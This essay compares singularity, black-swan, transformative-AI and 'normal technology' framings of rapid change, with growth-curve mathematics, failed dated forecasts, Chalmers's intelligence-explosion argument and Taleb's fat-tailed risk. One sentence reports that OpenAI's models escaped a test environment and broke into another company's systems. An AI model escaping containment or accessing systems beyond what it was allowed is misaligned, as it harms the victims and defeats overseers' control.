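# Singularity, black swans and transformative AI: competing ways to describe rapid technological change

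## The pace and the predictability of technological change

Technological change is the invention and adoption of new tools and methods. Historians and economists have long debated its speed. Since the mid-twentieth century, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that machines able to do intellectual work could greatly accelerate it. Recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made this a practical matter for governments and firms. Much of the disagreement is about how fast the change will come and how well anyone can predict it.

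Four terms recur in the debate. A technological singularity is a period in which progress becomes so fast that earlier models of the future stop working. The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb uses "black swan" for an event that an observer does not expect, that has an extreme impact, and that makes sense only afterwards. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, usually as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet and that its large economic and social effects will take decades.

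Each of these is a framing, a concept for describing change together with its assumptions about pace and predictability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that theirs is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. People use the other three terms in the same mixed way, mostly without saying so. They can use "singularity" to describe how computing has accelerated or to predict a date, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2045. They can also use it to give advice. According to the summary on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, the philosopher David Chalmers concludes that people must build the right values into the first such AI systems. People use "black swan" to describe a past shock, to predict that more will come from directions nobody is watching, and to recommend institutions that can absorb them. "Transformative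 AI" names a threshold that forecasters try to date and funders use to set priorities.

A reader can consistently accept one of these uses and reject another, for example by agreeing that today's AI is a tool but doubting that it will still be one in ten years. But the choice of word can affect policy. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, which collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, cites research in which AI researchers tended to define AI by technical function and policymakers by human-like performance. The policymakers' definitions may turn policy towards future threats.

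### Three growth curves

"Fast" growth can mean that a quantity grows by a high but steady percentage each year, or that the percentage itself rises. In the formulas below, x is the quantity (people, output, computing power), t is time in years, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes.

Exponential growth follows

dx/dt = g·x

where g is a constant growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, whatever the size of x. At 3% a year it is 23.1 years, for ever.

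Logistic growth starts in much the same way and then levels off:

dx/dt = g·x·(1 − x/K)

K is a ceiling, such as the number of animals a habitat can feed. While x is small, the bracket stays close to one and the curve looks exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

Hyperbolic growth follows

dx/dt = g·x^(1+b), with b above zero.

Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, g·x^b, which rises as x rises. If b is zero, growth is exponential.

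Suppose x starts at 1, with g = 0.03 a year and b = 1. The solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.03t). The first doubling takes 16.7 years, during which the growth rate rises from 3% to 6%. The second takes 8.3 years and the third 4.2. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 33.3 years, and x goes to infinity as t approaches that point. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The table compares this case with an exponential with the same g and a logistic curve with the same g and a ceiling of 10.

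| Growth in x | Exponential | Logistic (K = 10) | Hyperbolic (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 23.1 years | 27.0 years | 16.7 years |
| 2 to 4 | 23.1 years | 32.7 years | 8.3 years |
| 4 to 8 | 23.1 years | 59.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 8 to 16 | 23.1 years | never | 2.1 years |

The three curves are hard to tell apart early on. After ten years, x is 1.35 on the exponential, 1.30 on the logistic and 1.43 on the hyperbola, and ordinary measurement error could hide differences that small. The curves diverge sharply only later, when knowing which one applies is less useful.

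No real quantity becomes infinite, so a process that has followed the hyperbola must depart from it before year 33.3. The formula doesn't determine how. Growth might settle at a high steady rate, or the quantity might level off or collapse.

### A hyperbola with a date

The date predicted by one famous hyperbolic forecast has just arrived. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and calculated that it would reach infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. As a joke, they gave the exact day as Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday.

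Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, because its members compete for food, and logistic curves do fit fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that humans are an exception because they communicate and can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may be more capable. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people and estimated the exponent from the data. The estimate was almost exactly b = 1, as in the example above, and the historical figures typically deviated from the curve by about 7%.

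The forecast did well for three decades. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the real population was ahead of the forecast. Then it fell behind. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, on the forecast curve, humanity should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula gives about 17 billion people for 2016, but the actual population was about 7.5 billion.

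The 1960 formula's failure was visible in the growth rate before it was visible in the total. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. From about 1980 onwards, the formula required growth faster than that peak. The total stayed near the curve for another decade or so only because the rapid growth of the 1960s had put it ahead.

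The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a little harsh, because von Foerster and his co-authors urged societies to bring the average family down to just above two children. They left smaller families out of their projection because they thought a society would have to organise them. Their projection described the past well but failed as a prediction. Families did become smaller, as they had advised, but largely without the control mechanism they had in mind.

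*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) repeated the exercise with data up to 2023, plotting one divided by the population so that hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line falling to zero. From the 1800s to 2000, the points lie close to a line that would reach zero in 2030, but then they bend away from it. Yakovenko now expects the population to peak around 2030. However, the formula that replaces the hyperbola has a peak at that date by construction, so its fit to the data is weak evidence for the timing.

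Hyperbolas remain of interest because there is an economic reason to expect them. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles each input. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth accelerates because of technology, since everybody can use an idea at once, unlike a factory. Standard growth models avoid explosive growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of spending on it.

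Roodman also fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. When the model is started from 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047. Roodman does not believe output will become infinite, and takes this result as a sign that the model becomes inaccurate beyond some range, where a factor it leaves out begins to matter. One such factor may be delay, because innovations take time to spread, so growth comes in finite steps that can make output very large but not infinite. Another may be natural resources. In one of Roodman's simulations, the boom depletes them and output crashes.

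### Known odds and unknown odds

Within the fitted model, Roodman put the chance that output never explodes at 1 in 10^69. Roodman does not suggest treating this as a real-world probability, and nobody should. The calculation accounts for random shocks and imprecise estimates, but not for doubt about whether the equation has the right form. A century ago, the economist Frank Knight introduced the standard terms for this distinction, calling measurable chances "risk" and unmeasurable ones "uncertainty".

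Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" only for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or from records, as with fires. An insurer cannot predict whether a particular building will burn, but by insuring thousands of buildings it can turn the losses into a predictable cost. Champagne makers, in an example Knight took from an earlier writer, lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting and add the loss to the price. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which the odds are unknown, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group, and said that measurable risk is in effect not uncertainty at all. John Maynard Keynes took a similar view. SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*, an essay on the two economists, quotes his remark that roulette is not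 subject to uncertainty in this sense.

People often put odds on unique events, as Knight conceded. In one of his examples, an urn holds three red balls for every black one. A man who knows only that both colours are present must bet as if the chances were equal, while a man who knows the proportions bets at three to one. Both can act on their odds, but only the second man's odds reflect the actual proportions. Knight also allowed that one person's judgements form a rough class, in which errors partly cancel. Scoring forecasters on their past record relies on a similar idea. How far such a record can be trusted for a new kind of event depends on how closely the new questions resemble the old ones, which is disputed in the case of AI.

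Deep uncertainty extends Knight's idea from one person's ignorance to disagreement within a group. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and the AI debate arguably involves all three. An economist who expects technology to spread slowly and a computer scientist who expects AI to improve AI are working with different models, so another year of data may not bring them closer to agreement. Even if they agreed on when transformative AI would arrive, they could still disagree about whether to welcome it.

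### Fast and foreseeable, slow and surprising

Gradual technological change is not always safe, and rapid change can be predictable. In the computer industry, for example, the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. This growth was fast but easy to extrapolate, and engineers planned products around it.

People do not always make use of such forecasts. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. LawAI reports that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still grew less and less effective. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years, so officials could have foreseen that a fixed threshold would quickly become outdated.

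Slowly changing societies have also had terrible surprises. Between 10,000 and 3000 BCE the human population took about three thousand years to triple, by Yakovenko's estimate, and medieval economies still grew so slowly that few people could have noticed in a lifetime. Yet this slow growth did not help Europeans foresee the Black Death. Knight's scheme included such events, which are so revolutionary and unexpected that one can hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgement.

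In a middle case, people know the tendency but not the timing. Roodman simulated twenty histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BCE, using the same fitted equation but different random shocks. In one, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE; in others, it still had not by 5000 CE. Someone living in one of those histories could have had the right theory of growth and still been wrong about the date by thousands of years.

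People who agree on the pace of change can disagree completely about how predictable it is. Kurzweil and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge both expected a singularity, but Kurzweil extrapolated trends to predict the year it would arrive, while Vinge held that humans cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change but claim only limited foresight. They write that at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, it made sense to prepare for an industrial world but would have been futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Taleb's term "black swan" implies nothing about pace, since a black swan can occur in a stagnant economy or a booming one.

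## The singularity and its three meanings

Kurzweil and Vinge could use one word for such different views of prediction because "singularity" has never had a single meaning. The earliest use that later writers cite is in Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*, which recounts a conversation with von Neumann, a mathematician and computing pioneer, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life. Both seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gave no date or cause. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity does not approach any value, not even infinity, so the phrase may have implied unpredictability as well as speed, but one sentence of reported conversation is not enough to establish what von Neumann meant.

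Good (1965), a statistician, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought that human survival depended on building one early, and that one would probably be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his expectation that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry was closer to the mark, since today's leading systems are artificial neural networks.

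Vinge used "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and again ten years later at a NASA symposium. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, better known as "The Coming Technological Singularity", Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. The first three depend on better hardware, and he based his date mainly on hardware's steady improvement.

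Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would open a similar gap. He thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. He also rejected Good's hope that an ultraintelligent machine would be docile, arguing that it would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate.

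Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea to a wide public and gave dates for it. Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and humans and computers to essentially merge around 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) points out that forecasts like Kurzweil's rely on estimates of when people will be able to emulate a whole brain, which means simulating its inner processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers's impression was that most neuroscientists found those estimates too optimistic.

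### Three schools

By 2007 people were conflating the different ideas of the singularity, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks. Yudkowsky (2007) separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
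| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Nobody can predict what minds smarter than their own will do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than humans can design still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the loop surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

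The core claims support one another. Change can accelerate because intelligence produces technology, and improving intelligence could then make the future very strange. The strong claims conflict, because the dated forecasts that a smooth curve supports are impossible beyond an event horizon. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. That forecaster is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible under the strong event-horizon claim. The forecast also contradicts the strong explosion claim, since designers who think at the speed of transistors would not keep to a timetable set by human engineers. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims conflict too, though less openly, because anyone who says that AI will improve itself up to the limits of physics is also predicting what superhuman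 minds will do.

Of the strong claims, the event horizon seems to me the easiest to overstate, and chess shows why.

An amateur cannot predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but can predict with great confidence who will win, because the aim of chess is fixed and known. If a mind's aims are unknown, even the outcome is hard to predict. Shanahan (2012) defends the more pessimistic view with Wittgenstein's remark that people could not understand a talking lion. On this view, understanding depends on a shared form of life, including biology, values and culture, and an AI well beyond human level would be even harder to understand than the lion. How much people can foresee beyond the horizon therefore depends partly on how much they know about the AI systems' goals.

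Chalmers sorts the uses slightly differently. His loose sense, ever faster change with unpredictable consequences, merges the first two schools. His core sense is Good's intelligence explosion. His strict sense requires speed and intelligence to reach infinity at a finite date, as the hyperbola does. If each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, the first takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers says physics forbids this, but he sees little reason to think that human thought is anywhere near the physical limit.

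### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Chalmers rebuilt Good's paragraph as an argument whose premises a reader can accept or reject one at a time. In his terms, "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

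1. People will build AI within the next few centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

The conclusion is that superintelligence will arrive within centuries. These time limits are far more cautious than those of most advocates. Each step assumes that there is no "defeater", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban.

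Chalmers gives two reasons for the opening premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so deliberate designers should be able to produce it faster. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers avoids the objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The premise could still fail if the brain relied on nonphysical processes that nobody could copy, though he finds little evidence for that.

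The step from AI to AI+ works if people build the AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible because, as he notes, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, since copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy smarter. Machine learning does seem extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Since today's AI comes from machine learning, this premise is stronger now than it looked in 2010. It would fail if human intelligence were at or near a maximum, but that would be an odd coincidence.

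The argument depends mostly on its last premise. If each AI can build a successor better than itself by a fixed ratio, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. This requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. With a steady gain of 10% per generation, intelligence passes 100 times the starting level in the 49th generation. If the gains instead keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never exceeds about 1.21 times the starting level. Both sequences begin with the same 10% step, so one successful round of self-improvement would not show whether later gains will hold steady or shrink.

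Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but doubts that they will prevent one. He notes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing's designs led to the computer. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Turing also worked when the idea of a computer was within reach. An equally talented person a century earlier or later might have had a smaller effect.

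Many psychologists and philosophers doubt that "intelligence" names a single measurable thing, but the argument does not depend on that assumption. It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about. If programming and reasoning ability go together, for example, programs that are good at writing better programs would also improve at reasoning. The link is then the weakest part of the argument. Chalmers thinks it is more plausible for science than for happiness, and leaves open how far it extends.

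Chalmers expects that if anything stops the intelligence explosion, it will most likely be a lack of motivation. People may decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems may be disinclined to build their successors. When he raised the possibility of a government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they thought the United States would not impose one, for fear that another country would build AI+ first. In *The singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012) kept the thesis in the same conditional form.

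### The old dates in December 2026

Several of these writers gave dates, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

| Forecast | What it expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more probable than not | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Missed; he had already disowned the estimate |
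| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI around 2029, merger with computers around 2045 | Both dates still ahead |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Surprise if human-level AI came within three decades; better than even odds before 2100 | Three decades end in 2040 |

Whether Vinge's event has already happened depends on the test. On set problems, the best systems now do better than almost any person. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 previously unpublished problems in theoretical physics, at an average cost of under three dollars each. AI research is a more relevant test, because Good's loop depends on it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described one such test, FrontierML, in the issue of his newsletter just before *Import AI 482*. It gives AI agents a small budget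 to spend on data and computing, and measures how far they improve models on 21 machine-learning tasks. With $10 per task, a human researcher gained 56 points and the best AI, Claude Opus 5.5, gained 45.4. With $200, the figures were 66.1 and 58.8. The AI with $200 beat the human with $10, but lost at equal budgets. By Chalmers's definition, which sets the bar at the most intelligent human, the AI does not yet qualify as AI+ in AI research.

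The margin is small, however, and 2030 is four years away. Vinge's window and Kurzweil's 2029 both look much more plausible than they did for most of the time since 1993. Chalmers's scepticism about the next three decades looks weaker. He thought software was the main bottleneck and that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms.

Vinge also expected that, if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would fail to automate the design work needed for further improvement. The result would be very powerful machines, a golden age and an end of progress. In software, at least, the automation of design has advanced. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, says that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Volume of code is a crude measure of progress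 in design, but this increase is hard to reconcile with the stagnation Vinge described.

### Declarations that it has begun

Since 2025, leaders of AI companies have said that the singularity is already under way. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) was the first of these statements to attract wide attention. In it, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) explains that "takeoff" means the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and places Altman among those who expect it to be slow.

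Altman borrowed terms from all three schools. He used Vinge's idea of an event horizon, but also wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit", which contradicts the image of an opaque wall. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but conceded that this was different from a system rewriting its own code fully autonomously. His main claim belongs to the accelerating change school. He argued that progress is "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and that wonders become routine and people adapt.

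Altman described progress as a smooth curve, which let him predict when some advances would come. He thought 2026 would likely bring systems that can work out novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. AI's contributions to open mathematical problems show that the 2026 forecast was right. A stall of several years, or a jump too abrupt for people to adapt to, would count against the essay. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the essay's reassurance. In his view, by default, things will not go fine, and a smooth rise in capability does not guarantee a good outcome.

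On 25 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, Altman went further, saying on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, wrote much the same on X. Altman did not define the term. Read alongside his essay, the remark again means accelerating change, now at a stage he had waited for all his life. His claim is hard to test in this sense because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, on Altman's gradual view people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. A clear slowdown would still count against the claim, such as several generations of models with little improvement in what AI can do.

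Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. None of the three schools includes this condition. A machine could design a better successor because a person had asked for one, and that successor could then do the same.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter gave a more careful reply in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Following Vinge, they say a singularity requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and is more intelligent than humans. In their view, current AI meets neither condition. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, do not change while it runs, so the models in the July incident learned nothing from it. Making a model smarter takes another training run, which humans start. They also deny that humans and machines can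 be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

The point about frozen weights is true but does little to weaken Good's argument, which concerns machines that design other machines. A model with fixed weights can still train a successor. In 28% of the FrontierML runs, agents trained new parts for existing models or built a model from scratch. The objection about the human role is stronger, because people still decide what to train and when. An AI system that began and completed the training of a better successor without human direction would weaken that objection. Chalmers's version of the argument does not need the missing ladder, only one self-amplifying ability and its links to others. Riemer and Peter's reply is stronger against the claim that an intelligence explosion is under way than against the gradual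 change that Altman seems to have meant.

Clark made the most considered of the declarations on 17 October 2026, in a lecture to economists and policymakers at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he said, defining it as a period in which AI drastically speeds up scientific and technical progress, until humans find it hard to keep up. His evidence came mostly from science. AI had supplied core insights on long-standing mathematical problems, including the Jacobian conjecture and several posed by Paul Erdős. Biologists had used it to design viruses from scratch and identify drug candidates, and it could increasingly operate laboratory equipment on its own.

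Clark quoted Vinge and titled the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon", but he was claiming that AI is accelerating change. He did not claim that an intelligence explosion was complete. In June, in a conversation that Wisdom of Crowds recorded in New York, he had named 2028, if pressed, as the year recursive self-improvement might arrive. He also did not treat the future as unknowable, since he went on to describe it. According to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), he contrasted today's roughly ten million researchers with a possible billion virtual scientists, and imagined one human scientist leading hundreds or thousands of AI colleagues.

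The lecture also came with figures that people can check. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026) gives Anthropic's scenarios for annual US output in 2030, at 2025 prices. The baseline is $33.5 trillion, and the three AI scenarios are $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion. The highest assumes that AI takes over complex scientific research and improves itself recursively. Output near the baseline in 2030 would refute the highest scenario, but the lowest would be hard to rule out because it differs from the baseline by less than an ordinary forecasting error. That result would not refute Clark's claim about science either. According to an IMF staff note cited by EconoTimes, the economic effects depend on how widely people adopt AI, and on energy, data centres and institutions.

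Total research output would be a fairer test of Clark's claim. He noted that for half a century most countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher has become less productive. That trend could continue even if he is right, because a billion virtual scientists could discover far more in total while each discovers less. If laboratories are producing working drugs, materials and other tested results no faster in the early 2030s than they did before 2026, the singularity he described had not begun.

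## Black swans and fat-tailed risk

Kurzweil, Altman and Clark all extend a record of past progress into the future. Taleb studies situations in which such a record is a poor guide. The title of his best-known book, *The Black Swan* (2007), refers to an old European belief that all swans were white. Europeans had seen only white swans until travellers reached Australia, where a single black one was enough to disprove the belief.

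In the book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb defines a black swan by three attributes: nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and afterwards people invent explanations that make it seem predictable. His examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet. A black swan can be welcome, as many discoveries are. It can also be an event that everyone expected but that didn't happen.

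The third attribute concerns learning, because people who think they have explained a surprise tend to prepare for the same one again. Taleb writes that the French had studied history but learned from it too precisely. After the First World War, they fortified the route of the previous German invasion, and Hitler's army went round the wall.

*The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) illustrates the basic problem with a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Each day adds to the statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001 the farmer kills it. The turkey's data were accurate, and its confidence was highest on the last evening. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because they would not have shown why the farmer was feeding it. Taleb had bankers in mind. A friend of his had bought a package of subprime loans on the argument that thirty years of history showed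 the trade was safe.

### Mediocristan and Extremistan

Taleb sorts random quantities into two imaginary countries. In Mediocristan, which includes height, weight and lifespan, no single case changes the total much. If the heaviest person on Earth joins a group of a thousand people, the group's total weight barely changes. In Extremistan, which includes wealth, book sales, market losses and deaths in war, one case can be larger than all the others combined. If Bill Gates joins the same group, he owns nearly all of its wealth.

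In Mediocristan, the higher a value already is, the less it can be expected to rise. According to the insurance tables Taleb uses, a newborn girl in a rich country can expect to live to about 79, a woman of 79 can expect ten more years, and a woman of 90 can expect 4.7. Wars, by contrast, have no typical size. Taleb estimates that a war known to have killed more than 5 million people should be expected to kill about 10 million or more, and that one with more than 500 million deaths might kill a billion.

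Distributions of this second kind have fat tails, meaning that rare extreme events account for much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible value is 1, the chance that a value X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly large values become rare, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. An exponent of 1.16 produces the 80/20 pattern, in which the largest fifth of cases make up 80% of the total. For this exponent, the mean, α/(α − 1), is 7.25. Values above any threshold K average 7.25 times K and contribute a share K^(1−α) of the mean.

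| Threshold K | Chance of exceeding it | Average of the values above it | Their share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 14 | 72.5 | 69% |
| 100 | 1 in 209 | 725 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,020 | 7,250 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 43,700 | 72,500 | 23% |

Values above 1,000 are very rare but supply a third of the mean. Suppose X is the damage from a type of accident, and an analyst has records of 1,000 accidents. There is a 72% chance that none of them exceeds 1,000, in which case the recorded average will tend to be about 4.9, a third too low, and the records will not reveal the error. If one of the accidents instead causes damage of 7,250, the average rises to about 12. Past data therefore usually understate the risk, but a single extreme observation can make it look much higher.

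Extreme values matter much less in a normal distribution, or bell curve, than in a fat-tailed one. Suppose men's heights average 175 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm. About one man in 3,000 is taller than 199 cm, and these men account for only 0.04% of all men's combined height. An estimate of the average based on just thirty men will typically be off by about a centimetre.

A fat-tailed quantity can require far more data than a normally distributed one to give an equally reliable average. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, estimate that a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.13, slightly fatter-tailed than the one above, needs a hundred trillion observations to match thirty from a normal distribution. At an exponent of 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average of past data does not converge to a finite value. Cirillo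 (2020), in *Forecasting*, calls such quantities trivially unpredictable. He also cites Taleb's rule of thumb that anything with an exponent up to 2.5 is unpredictable in practice.

Taleb and his co-authors estimate a tail exponent below 1 for pandemic deaths, which implies an infinite mean. The true mean must be finite, since no pandemic can kill more people than exist. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, nevertheless treats such quantities as unbounded when the upper limit is remote. This is reasonable as a warning about averages, but the "infinite risk" exists only in the model.

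Ordinary uncertainty about a growth rate can also produce fat tails. Over fifty years, continuous growth of 2% a year multiplies a quantity by 2.7, growth of 4% by 7.4 and growth of 8% by 55. Equal errors in the rate therefore produce very unequal errors in the result. Taleb and colleagues show that if the growth rate follows an exponential distribution, which has no fat tail, the growing quantity follows a fat-tailed power law. They were writing about infections, but the same arithmetic applies to computing power or economic output.

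### The fourth quadrant

Fat tails matter more for some decisions than for others. Some payoffs depend only on whether an event happens, like a bet on a football match, while others depend on the event's size, like the cost of a flood. Taleb's map of the limits of statistics combines these two kinds of payoff with his two kinds of randomness.

| Payoff | Mediocristan | Extremistan |
|---|---|---|
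| Depends only on yes or no | First quadrant: statistics works very well | Second quadrant: known problems, but few real decisions are this simple |
| Depends on size | Third quadrant: statistics works surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: the domain of black swans |

In the fourth quadrant, Taleb advises people not to base decisions on statistical estimates, partly because they lack the data. By his rough rule, estimating the frequency of an event that happens every 1,000 days takes about 3,000 days of records, and one that happens every 5,000 days takes 15,000. Yet the rare events may be the ones that matter. In one portfolio exposed to British interest rates, the day the European Monetary System collapsed accounted for close to 99% of the variation over twenty years.

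Small errors in the exponent also have large effects. In about 40,000 calculations on economic data, Taleb found that estimates of α were typically off by more than 1. In the Pareto example, raising α from 1.16 to 2.16 cuts the chance of a value above 1,000 from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 3 million, and cuts the share of the mean that comes from such values from a third to about 0.03%.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, in which Taleb and colleagues write that the properties of tail exponents become clear rather quickly and that these exponents are better to study than single forecasts. Both positions can be true only if data can show that a tail is fat without showing exactly how fat. A government could then learn that it is in the fourth quadrant, but not how much to spend on protection.

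### Predicting an event and predicting its size

Someone can forecast the market's direction correctly and still lose money. Taleb describes a trader who told his manager that the market would probably go up, although the trader had bet on it going down. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a 1% rise and a 10% chance of a 20% fall. The average outcome is a loss of 1.1%, so betting on a fall is sensible even though a rise is more likely. Taleb compares a forecast that leaves out the size of the change to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

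Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, express the difference in a formula. Let P_K be the probability that X exceeds a threshold K, and G_K the contribution of such outcomes to the mean. Then

G_K = K·P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

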